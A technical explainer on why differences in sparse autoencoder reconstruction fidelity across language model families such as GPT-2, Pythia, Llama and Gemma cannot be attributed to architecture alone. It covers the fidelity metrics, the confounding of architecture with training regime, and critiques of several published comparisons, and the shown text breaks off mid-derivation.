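# Separating architecture from training regime when comparing autoencoder fidelity across language model families

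## What autoencoder fidelity measures, and what counts as architecture

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as a topic or a programming language. Fidelity is how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. It varies between language models, including between the well-known open families GPT-2 (OpenAI), Pythia (EleutherAI), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google). These families differ in architecture, roughly the design of the computation, but their developers also trained them on different text and for different lengths of time. A gap in fidelity between two of them therefore has several possible causes.

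### The parts of a language model

A language model predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word, part of a word or single byte from a fixed vocabulary, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), one tokenizer keeps "dogs" whole and another splits it into "dog" and "s". The model then converts each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model width.

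That vector is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Earlier layers can influence later ones only through this stream, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a bottleneck. The stream is also the usual place to attach an autoencoder.

A layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms each position separately. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size, usually right before it enters a block. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Designs also differ in where they apply normalization. Gemma 2, for example, applies RMSNorm at both the start and the end of every block.

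A plain MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (a "neuron"), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width *d*. A gated MLP computes two sets of numbers from the input and multiplies them, so one set can switch the other on or off. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and gated MLPs of 9,216 neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many MLPs and routes each token to only a few of them. One Gemma 4 model listed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has 128 experts of 704 neurons each in a layer, alongside an MLP of 2,112 neurons.

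### From an activation to a few features and back

The model whose activations an autoencoder rebuilds is the subject model. Take an activation *x*, a vector of *d* numbers, and a dictionary of *n* features. In the TopK design of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

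The encoder subtracts a learned offset *b* from the activation *x*, then scores every feature using a matrix with one row per feature. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix has one column per feature, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. The reconstruction *x̂* is the sum of the kept features' directions, each multiplied by its score, plus *b*. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

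Other designs reach sparsity by a penalty during training. The JumpReLU autoencoders of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for each feature, so that a difficult token can switch on more features than an easy one. The measure of sparsity common to all of them is L0, the average number of active features on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert_0.$$

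For a TopK autoencoder, L0 is *k*. With a sparsity penalty, L0 results from training, so researchers have to tune the penalty to reach a target L0.

In a toy example, the width is 2 and the dictionary holds three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder's rows are the same three directions, the offset is zero, and *k* = 1. The activation (3, 4) scores 3, 4 and 5 on the three features. TopK keeps the 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3, 4) exactly. The activation (4, 1) scores 4, 1 and 3.2, so TopK keeps the 4 and the autoencoder returns (4, 0), with a squared error of 1. The activations (0, 3) and (1, 0) are reconstructed exactly because each lies along a feature direction.

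### Two ways to score the error

The first score compares the error with the spread of the activations themselves. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where x̄ is the mean activation. In the toy case the four errors sum to 1. The mean is (2, 2), and each activation happens to lie at a squared distance of 5 from it, which makes 20 in all. FVU is 1/20, or 0.05. An autoencoder that always returned the mean would score 1.

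FVU weights every direction by its variance, so a few coordinates with extreme values can dominate it. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) also reports a "content FVU" that leaves out the most dominant direction. FVU also depends on how the activations are prepared. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 before computing errors, which gives each token a similar weight. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by the same number, so longer vectors still count for more, and they leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. Two published FVU figures may therefore differ for reasons other than the models' designs.

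The second score asks how much the error harms the subject model's predictions. The researcher runs the model, replaces the activation at one place with its reconstruction, and lets the later layers carry on from there. The splice cost is the resulting rise in cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token:

$$\text{splice cost} = \mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x).$$

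Splice cost is measured in nats. A value of 0.12 means that the geometric mean probability of the true token falls by about 11%.

Autoencoders with similar FVU can differ in how much they raise the model's loss when their reconstructions are spliced in. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU across the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, but splicing consistently raised the loss more for the residual stream. They suggest this is probably because a single block contributes only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in its output is a small error in what later layers receive.

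### Why "loss recovered" misleads across models

Many papers convert the splice cost into a percentage. They measure a third loss, with the activation replaced by zeros, and compute

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\hat{x}) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}{\mathrm{CE}(0) - \mathrm{CE}(x)}.$$

Perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The problem is that the denominator depends on how much the subject model's loss rises when its activations are replaced with zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect clearly because it reports all three losses for autoencoders on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Losses here are in nats.

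| Model and place | L0 | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss with zeros | Splice cost | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, stream, layer 12 | 77.1 | 1.970 | 2.091 | 10.656 | 0.121 | 98.6% |
| Gemma-7B, stream, layer 20 | 67.3 | 2.543 | 2.661 | 19.589 | 0.119 | 99.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B, stream, layer 20 | 38.7 | 1.970 | 2.387 | 10.458 | 0.417 | 95.1% |
| Gemma-7B, stream, layer 13 | 5.4 | 2.543 | 3.015 | 30.359 | 0.472 | 98.3% |
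| Gemma-7B, MLP output, layer 13 | 36.0 | 2.543 | 2.553 | 2.588 | 0.011 | 76.4% |

The first two autoencoders raise loss by nearly the same amount, but the share of loss left unrecovered is 1.4% in Pythia and 0.7% in Gemma, because zeroing the residual stream raises loss by 8.7 nats in Pythia and 17.0 in Gemma. In the next pair, the Gemma autoencoder raises loss more but leaves a smaller share unrecovered. The autoencoder in the last row raises loss by far the least but has the worst percentage, because zeroing that one MLP in Gemma-7B raises loss by only 0.045 nats.

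Even the tokenizer can affect the baseline. Replacing the residual stream after Gemma-7B's final layer with zeros gives a loss of 12.45 nats, which is the natural logarithm of Gemma's vocabulary size, about 256,000. The output layer then assigns every token the same probability, so the loss at that point in the network depends only on vocabulary size.

The percentage can overstate an autoencoder's fidelity. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula, but the spliced model's loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) still used the zero baseline. This baseline does little harm when two autoencoders share a subject model and a layer, because they share a denominator. Across subject models, it is safer to compare the increase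 in loss from splicing, measured in nats.

### Fidelity is a curve

In the toy case, deleting the third feature means the activation (3, 4) is reconstructed as (0, 4), which raises the total error from 1 to 10 and FVU from 0.05 to 0.5. If the two remaining features can both be active at once, every activation is reconstructed exactly and FVU falls to 0. The activations are the same throughout, but fidelity changes with the dictionary size *n* and L0, so a fidelity figure means little without both.

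Real autoencoders behave the same way, if less abruptly. Among the Gated autoencoders on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the splice cost falls from 0.66 nats at an L0 of 8 to 0.23 at 29 and 0.07 at 123. For autoencoders on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the normalized error, which is FVU in all but name, to a formula in both quantities:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

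With 131,072 features and *k* = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42. Raising *k* to 128 lowers it to 0.34, multiplying the dictionary size by eight instead lowers it to 0.36, and making both changes lowers it to 0.28. The second term does not depend on the dictionary size *n*, so at *k* = 32 an error of about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary grew. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse features do not capture. They also warn that the formula holds only for small *k*, because reconstruction becomes trivial as *k* approaches the model width.

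The curve also shifts with depth. The autoencoders in *DLM-Scope* (2026), trained on language models that generate text by diffusion, typically needed a larger L0 in deeper layers to reach the same fidelity. A fair comparison should therefore use whole curves from corresponding layers. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) advise training autoencoders at several L0 values between 20 and 200.

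They also call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. An unlimited dictionary could store every activation as its own feature and reconstruct perfectly with *k* = 1, while explaining nothing. Interpretability scores don't settle whether the features are meaningful either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they stayed high for autoencoders with key parts frozen at random values. An effect of architecture on fidelity would therefore show that architecture changes how well sparse sums fit the activations, but it might not show whether the features mean anything.

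### Where architecture ends and training begins

Architecture here means the computation that a model's design fixes before training: the kind and position of normalization, the type of attention, the position encoding, whether the MLPs are plain or gated, and whether the layers are dense or mixture-of-experts. The training regime is everything else that shapes the weights, including the data, the tokenizer, the number of tokens, the optimizer, the learning rate, the random seed, and any distillation (training on another model's outputs).

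Researchers comparing image recognition models faced the same problem earlier. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) treats a model's accuracy as a function of architecture, training setting and noise, and shows that architecture and training setting interact. Under one training recipe, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, beat the transformer DeiT-S by 79.9% to 79.6%. Under another, DeiT-S won by 80.4% to 79.2%. Changing the random seed alone moved ResNet-50's accuracy by a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so only the first margin is thin. Which design was more accurate depended on the recipe, and the same may also be true of autoencoder fidelity.

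Width is one of three borderline cases. Designers fix it before training, but a small and a large GPT-2 share a design, so it is more useful to treat width as a size that a comparison must take into account. Width also affects the measurement directly. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK autoencoders with 32 active features (an L0 of 32) left 24% of the variance unexplained on Pythia-70M, whose width is 512, and about 50% on Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096. If the number of active features is instead 1/32 of each model's width, 16 and 128, the figures are 32% and 34%. The two autoencoders also differed in relative dictionary size and in their share of dead features (ones that never activate), so the close match may be partly luck. Still, most of an apparent gap between families can disappear when the comparison adjusts for width differently.

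The tokenizer counts as training regime here because researchers can vary it while the layers stay the same. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers, and the models in *TokEval* (2026) cover 46 tokenizer configurations with architecture, data and hyperparameters held constant. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) describes a similar set-up, with only the embedding and output layers resized to fit the vocabulary. The tokenizer does set the size of the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. At a width of 768, the table needs about 0.2 million parameters for a vocabulary of 259 entries and about 197 million for one of 256,000.

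Token count is awkward to hold equal because the same number of tokens can cover very different amounts of text. In the TokSuite models, 100 billion tokens amounted to about 100 gigabytes of text with a byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. The increase in loss from splicing in the autoencoder's reconstructions is also averaged per token, so an increase of 0.12 nats per token is 0.12 nats per byte with the byte-level tokenizer and about 0.025 with Gemma 2's.

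The learning rate is harder to classify because it belongs to the training regime, but some designs train well only at certain rates. Suppose a model without normalization diverges at the rate that suits its normalized counterpart. Using that rate for both would compare a working model with one that failed to train, and lowering it only for the unnormalized model would make the two differ in both normalization and learning rate. Wightman and colleagues note that even a shared training recipe may favour one design. Tuning the recipe separately for each design is legitimate, but it measures the combined effect of the design and the training that suits it.

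### The question

How would fidelity change if one component of the subject model were different and everything else in training stayed the same? Write F(A, R) for the fidelity of an autoencoder on a model with architecture A and training regime R, at a given layer, L0 and dictionary size. For an architecture A′ that differs from A in one component, the effect is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[F(A', R) - F(A, R)\big],$$

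where the average runs over the random seeds of both the subject models and the autoencoders. F may be FVU or the splice cost, and Δ may differ from one L0 to the next.

"Everything else" covers the developers' choices of data, data order, tokenizer, number of training steps and optimizer. It does not cover the consequences of changing the component. If a different normalization leads to larger activations or a lower final loss, and fidelity changes as a result, that change is part of the effect. Forcing the two models to have equal losses would remove some of the effect being measured. Δ may also depend on R. Gated MLPs might raise fidelity after a short training run but make no difference after a long one, and each result would then hold only for its own regime.

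## Why GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma cannot by themselves reveal an effect of architecture

Measuring Δ requires two models that differ in one component and share every choice their developers made about training. No pair of models from different families among GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Gemma comes close to meeting this requirement. Even if researchers knew the exact fidelity of every model, several explanations would fit a gap between two families equally well.

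### Four recipes

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2 and WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI trained it on. According to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the smallest version of GPT-2, WebText contains 40 gigabytes of text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI never released the collection. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a research suite of models that share one design, in eight sizes, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. The details of Llama 3.1 come from Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and those of Gemma 2 from Google's, *Gemma 2* (2024).

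The families differ in whether attention heads share keys and values, and in how position is encoded. In multi-head attention, several units called heads each compute their own queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a head reads and what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share keys and values. GPT-2 adds a trained vector for each position to the residual stream, while rotary schemes rotate the queries and keys inside the attention block by an angle that depends on position.

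| Family | Normalization | MLP | Attention | Positions | Corpus | Vocabulary | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm before each block | Plain | Multi-head | Learned | WebText | 50,257 | No |
| Pythia | LayerNorm before each block | Plain | Multi-head, in parallel with the MLP | Rotary, on a quarter of each head's dimensions | The Pile | About 50,000 | No |
| Llama 3.1 | RMSNorm before each block | Gated | Grouped-query | Rotary | Meta's own mix, with 17% code and 8% multilingual text | 128,000 | No |
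| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm before and after each block | Gated | Grouped-query, alternating between a 4,096-token window and the full context | Rotary | Google's own mix of web pages, code and science articles | 256,128 | Yes (2B and 9B) |

Llama and Gemma, the two families with gated MLPs, also use RMSNorm and grouped-query attention, and they have larger vocabularies than GPT-2 and Pythia. Only Gemma 2 normalizes after each block, and its 2B and 9B models are also the only ones here that were trained by distillation, on a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token.

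Sizes and training lengths vary within families as well as between them.

| Model | Width | Layers | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Same, without embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 124 million | Never published | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12 | 162 million | 300 billion | 1,850 | 3,530 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 44 | 47 |
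| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 8.0 billion | About 15 trillion | About 1,900 | About 2,100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 26 | 2.6 billion | 2 trillion | 760 | 990 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 42 | 9.2 billion | 8 trillion | 870 | 960 |

One pass through GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text, at roughly four bytes per token, would be about 10 billion tokens, or 80 per parameter, but OpenAI did not publish the number of passes. Meta gives 15 trillion tokens for the whole Llama 3 corpus and no separate count for the 8B model.

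Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B trained on the same tokens in the same order, so the smaller model had 42 times as many training tokens per parameter. The ratio rises to 76 if embedding tables are excluded, since they make up almost half of the smaller model. A common rule of thumb is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Pythia-6.9B had about twice that many, and Pythia-160M had more than 90 times as many.

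Two families matched on one of these columns tend to differ on another. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same width and depth, but Llama was trained on about 43 times as many tokens per parameter. Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on nearly the same number of tokens per parameter, but Llama is five times as wide and was trained on 50 times as many tokens in total.

### Many explanations for four averages

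The difficulty is easiest to see in a linear model. Let *F* be the fidelity of autoencoder *j* on subject model *i*, and let *x* stand for coded properties of the subject model, such as 1 for a gated MLP and 0 for a plain one:

$$F_{ij} = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The coefficient β for gated MLPs is the architectural effect that a researcher would like to know. Now let *D* be a family indicator, equal to 1 if model *i* belongs to family *f* and 0 otherwise. A property that takes one value *c* throughout each family is a combination of the indicators:

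$$x_{ik} = \sum_f c_{kf} D_{if}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{ij} = \sum_f \Big(\alpha + \sum_k \beta_k c_{kf}\Big) D_{if} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The data determine only the four bracketed sums, one per family. Any two sets of coefficients that produce the same four sums fit every observation equally well.

The table below is a design matrix for six properties, three of architecture and three of the training regime. The FVU scores are invented, and the table omits width.

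| | Constant | Rotary positions | Corpus with a code collection | Gated MLP | Vocabulary over 100,000 | Normalization after blocks | Distillation | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pythia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Coefficients A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 | |
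| Coefficients B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | −0.04 | |

Both sets of coefficients reproduce all four scores exactly, although every difference is attributed to architecture in set A and to training in set B. The scores don't determine even the sign of an effect, because coefficients of −0.05 for gated MLPs and 0.13 for large vocabularies also add up to 0.08.

Coding the properties more finely would not make the coefficients unique. Replacing the vocabulary column with the logarithm of vocabulary size would make it differ from the column for gated MLPs, but the matrix would still have four rows and seven columns. There would therefore still be at least three independent ways to change the coefficients without changing any prediction. A researcher could make the fit unique by keeping only four columns, but almost any other four would also fit perfectly, so the quality of the fit could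 not show which properties matter.

Penalizing large coefficients also gives a single answer, but the penalty, not the data, determines how the effect is divided. If two columns are identical, ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of squared coefficients, splits the effect equally between them regardless of each column's true effect.

### Why more autoencoders or more layers do not help

Training another autoencoder on a model that already has one makes the family's average more precise, but it repeats a row of the matrix, so there are still only four distinct rows. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting the different sparsity levels, all for Gemma 2.

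Suppose that families differ for reasons other than the component of interest with a standard deviation τ, and that autoencoders on one family vary with a standard deviation σ. With *m* autoencoders per family, the variance of a family's average around the value its architecture alone would give is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

If τ is 0.05 and σ is 0.02, going from one autoencoder to 100 lowers the standard deviation only from 0.054 to 0.050. A regression that treats every autoencoder as an independent observation would leave out τ and give an error bar ten times narrower, which would look like strong evidence for whichever property the researcher had included.

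Part of τ comes from chance in training the subject model. Biderman and colleagues trained each Pythia model once, because they estimated that 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. Even a thousand autoencoders trained on one of these models cannot show how fidelity would vary if the model were retrained with a different seed.

Comparing more layers fails for a similar reason. Fidelity changes with depth, but nearly every architectural property is the same in all layers of a model. Gemma 2's attention is an exception, since its layers alternate between a 4,096-token window and the full context. Comparing neighbouring layers, which share their data, tokenizer and training, still does not isolate the attention type. Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their autoencoders on sequences of 1,024 tokens, which fit entirely inside the window, so any difference between the two kinds of layer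 would come from what they had learned on longer texts. The residual stream also carries the output of all earlier layers, windowed or not, so the two kinds of layer never produce separate streams to compare.

More sizes within a family do add new rows, but the new variation is in size. In Pythia it comes with a collinearity of its own. All sizes trained on the same number of tokens *T*, so for a model with *N* parameters

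$$\log(T/N) = \log T - \log N,$$

where log *T* is constant. Tokens per parameter therefore carry the same information as size. Pythia's 154 saved checkpoints per model can separate the two: the 160M model reaches 44 tokens per parameter, the final figure for the 6.9B model, between its checkpoints at 3,000 and 4,000 steps. The architecture is the same at every checkpoint.

A family whose models differ in the component itself would help. Developers already train such models for their own purposes. Google compared two 9B versions of Gemma 2, one with multi-head and one with grouped-query attention, which averaged 50.3 and 50.8 on four benchmarks. A deeper 9B model scored 52.0, against 50.8 for a wider one with the same number of parameters. Google also trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens with and without distillation, and the two versions scored 67.7 and 60.3 on three benchmarks. A study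 of fidelity needs pairs like these, but *Gemma 2* reports the results as benchmark scores, which do not measure how well an autoencoder would reconstruct the models' activations.

More families would help in principle, though each adds only one row to the comparison. In practice, a new family that combines gated MLPs, RMSNorm and rotary positions with a large vocabulary and trillions of training tokens adds a row much like Llama's.

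### Confounders and mediators

A causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to their effects, shows which of these differences a comparison has to remove. The developer and year of release have arrows to architecture, data, tokenizer, width and training length, because a team chooses all five based on the methods and money available at the time. Each of the five has an arrow to fidelity.

Architecture can also affect massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These values can account for most of the variance of the activations, so they can affect fidelity. Training length and data can also affect massive activations.

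Architecture and fidelity are then associated for two reasons. The paths that follow the arrows forward from architecture to fidelity make up the effect of architecture. Other paths go back from architecture to the developer who chose it, then forward to the data the same developer chose, and from there to fidelity. These paths would produce an association even if architecture had no effect. Data, tokenizer, width and training length all lie on such paths, so they are confounders, and a fair comparison holds them equal.

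Massive activations are a mediator, because architecture influences fidelity partly through them. The total effect of a component, which Δ measures, includes the changes in fidelity that come through massive activations. The direct effect is the effect with massive activations held at their level before the change. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose a new normalization makes ordinary content harder to reconstruct, raising FVU by 0.03, but also creates massive activations that take up much of the variance and are easy to reconstruct, lowering FVU by 0.10. The direct effect is +0.03 and the total effect is −0.07. Someone choosing a model on which autoencoders achieve low FVU would want the total effect, while someone asking whether the design makes ordinary content less sparse would want the direct effect.

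Adjusting for everything measurable, including massive activations, can introduce bias into a comparison across families. For example, two models may have equally strong massive activations, one because of its normalization and the other because of long training. Comparing models at equal strength pairs the first model's normalization with short training and the second's with long training. Any effect of training length on fidelity then looks like a direct effect of normalization.

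Content FVU, which leaves out the dominant direction, avoids some of the problems of adjusting for a mediator because it changes the score instead. But it does not hold massive activations equal between two models, so if they change how a model represents ordinary content, that change still affects the score.

### Two published comparisons

Researchers often compare families using autoencoders that other people have already trained, so the autoencoders differ as well as the models. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) evaluated released autoencoders on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Among those trained with a sparsity penalty, Gemma did best. Splicing in the autoencoder raised its loss by 0.031 nats, compared with 0.114 for Pythia and 0.142 for GPT-2. But Gemma's autoencoder also had the highest L0, at 1,272, compared with 501 for Pythia and 51 for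 GPT-2. Among the TopK autoencoders, Pythia did best at 0.010 nats, followed by Gemma at 0.031 and GPT-2 at 0.114. L0 was 32 for GPT-2 and 640 for the other two, which is close to Pythia's entire width of 768.

Yin and colleagues tested whether a trainable activation function improves an autoencoder, rather than ranking subject models. They compared each new autoencoder with the one it started from, on the same model and at nearly the same L0. On Pythia-160M, the new activation function and some further training reduced the loss added by splicing in the penalty-trained autoencoder from 0.114 to 0.018. This reduction, on a single subject model, is larger than the gap between the penalty-trained autoencoders on Gemma and Pythia.

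Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, do compare subject models, in an appendix. They report that reconstruction error falls as the language model gets larger, from Pythia-70M to GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. All three autoencoders read the residual stream, and the team gave each model the same short prompts about months, weekdays and chemical elements. The autoencoders themselves came from three different releases:

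| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 768 | 2,304 |
| Layer, counting from 0 | 5 of 6 layers | 11 of 12 layers | 19 of 26 layers |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| Dictionary size divided by width | 64.0 | 42.7 | 28.4 |
| Mean squared error on months, smallest shift | 471 | 58 | 44 |
| Mean squared error on months, largest shift | 248 | 49 | 40 |

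The errors are in raw units, so they are not comparable between models whose activations differ in scale. Doubling the length of every activation would quadruple the errors without making the autoencoder any worse. The errors also come from an experiment that moved clusters of feature activations apart before decoding, and Pythia's error fell by almost half as the shift grew. The layers differ too, since the autoencoders take activations from the last layer of Pythia and GPT-2 but from a layer about three-quarters of the way through Gemma.

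Sun and colleagues attribute the trend to sparsity, arguing that sparser autoencoders reconstruct less well. They report activation frequencies of about 0.00026% for the Pythia autoencoder, 0.0039% for GPT-2 and 0.03% for Gemma. If these are the average share of the dictionary active on each token, they correspond to about 0.09, 1.3 and 20 features. But Yin and colleagues measured 32 active features per token for the same GPT-2 release at another layer, so the percentages probably measure something else. In any case, sparsity is a property of the autoencoders, so if it accounts for the trend, the comparison gives no reason to think that larger language models are easier to reconstruct.

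With one model per family, ranking the three cases by model size, width, relative dictionary size or reported sparsity gives the same order or its exact reverse, so comparing their errors cannot show which of these explains the differences. Sun and colleagues list regularization, which controls sparsity, as something they did not hold constant. Their main finding, that moving the clusters apart is associated with lower error, comes from changes within each autoencoder, so it does not depend on the ranking of models.

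*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M. Mamba is a state space model, which has no attention and compresses all earlier text into a hidden state of fixed size. The team ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, with the same tokenizer, and read the residual stream at the midpoint of each. Both models were trained on the Pile, though this Pythia model used a version with near-duplicates removed, so their training data differ less than those of most model families.

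The autoencoders were less well matched. For Pythia, Nagaraj and colleagues used a released autoencoder with 32,768 features, or 64 times the model's width. They found no suitable one for Mamba, so they trained their own with 12,288 features, or 16 times Mamba's width.

The team comparing Mamba with Pythia measured the overlap between features, not fidelity. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. The team counted features scoring above 0.35 as aligned, which included all but three of the Mamba features, and concluded that the two architectures learn nearly the same concepts.

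If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means that they share about 52% of their active tokens. Two unrelated features would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52% of all tokens, so whether 0.35 is high depends on how often the features are active. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds from the observed range and that they still need a comparison with random pairs of features.

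They also acknowledge that the unequal dictionaries could distort both conclusions. Pythia's larger dictionary may inflate the overlap by offering more candidates for a match, and Mamba's smaller one may force unrelated patterns into a single feature. They found one such feature in Mamba, active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capitalized fragments. Its best match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables.

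Nagaraj and colleagues attribute the mixed feature to Mamba's limited hidden state. They argue that if the dictionary were just too small, it would merge patterns arbitrarily, whereas this feature combines formatting and boundary tokens. That argument is weak because a small dictionary has to merge some patterns, and merging rare formatting patterns adds little reconstruction error. Nagaraj and colleagues call their argument qualitative and the finding a hypothesis, and they say that settling it requires autoencoders with equal expansion factors on both models.

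## One autoencoder recipe applied to ten released models

Researchers can avoid unequal dictionaries by training their own autoencoders on every subject model in the same way. Delisle and Tan did so for ten released models: GPT-2 small, Pythia at 70M, 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, resembles Llama in design, with RMSNorm before each block, gated MLPs, grouped-query attention and rotary positions. Delisle and Tan set out to show how massive activations distort autoencoder scores and did not rank families, but they tabulate fidelity figures for five families under one recipe.

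### The recipe

Delisle and Tan ran each model on five million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They recorded the residual stream after the middle block and trained TopK autoencoders on it, with 64 active features and a dictionary four times the model width. They used the same optimizer, learning rate, batch size and number of steps for every model. Each of the 20,000 steps drew 4,096 activations at random, so training used each activation about 16 times. For every model except the 70B Llama, they scored the autoencoders on 200,000 held-out WikiText tokens and averaged over three to five autoencoder seeds.

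The recipe removes most differences between the autoencoders but none between the subject models. It also treats the models unequally, because L0, the number of active features, stays at 64 while model width ranges from 512 to 4,096. The active features therefore equal 12.5% of the width in Pythia-70M but only 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. Even within Pythia, where the design stays the same, reconstruction of ordinary content gets worse as the models get larger, so a comparison between families needs models of equal width.

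### How massive activations take over FVU

In the middle layers of these models, 70% to 99.9% of the activation variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Massive activations cause this concentration. According to earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite, early MLP blocks write these extreme values, and the tokens that carry them become attention sinks, which draw attention from later tokens largely regardless of the text's content.

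A few extreme tokens can dominate the variance. Suppose ordinary activations have a total variance of 1, and 1% of tokens also have a value of 60 along one direction. Those tokens add a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 60², or about 36, along that direction, which is 97% of the total.

The effect on FVU follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Let *e* be the reconstruction error on a token. It splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to ‖e‖². The variance splits in the same way. Write *V* for the total variance, *V*₁ for the variance along PC1 and *w*₁ = *V*₁/*V* for PC1's share. Then

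$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2}{V} = \frac{V_1}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\parallel}\rVert^2}{V_1} + \frac{V-V_1}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_{\perp}\rVert^2}{V-V_1},$$

which is

$$\mathrm{FVU_{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU_{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU_{content}}.$$

Autoencoders reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In Delisle and Tan's measurements, error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term therefore nearly vanishes, and

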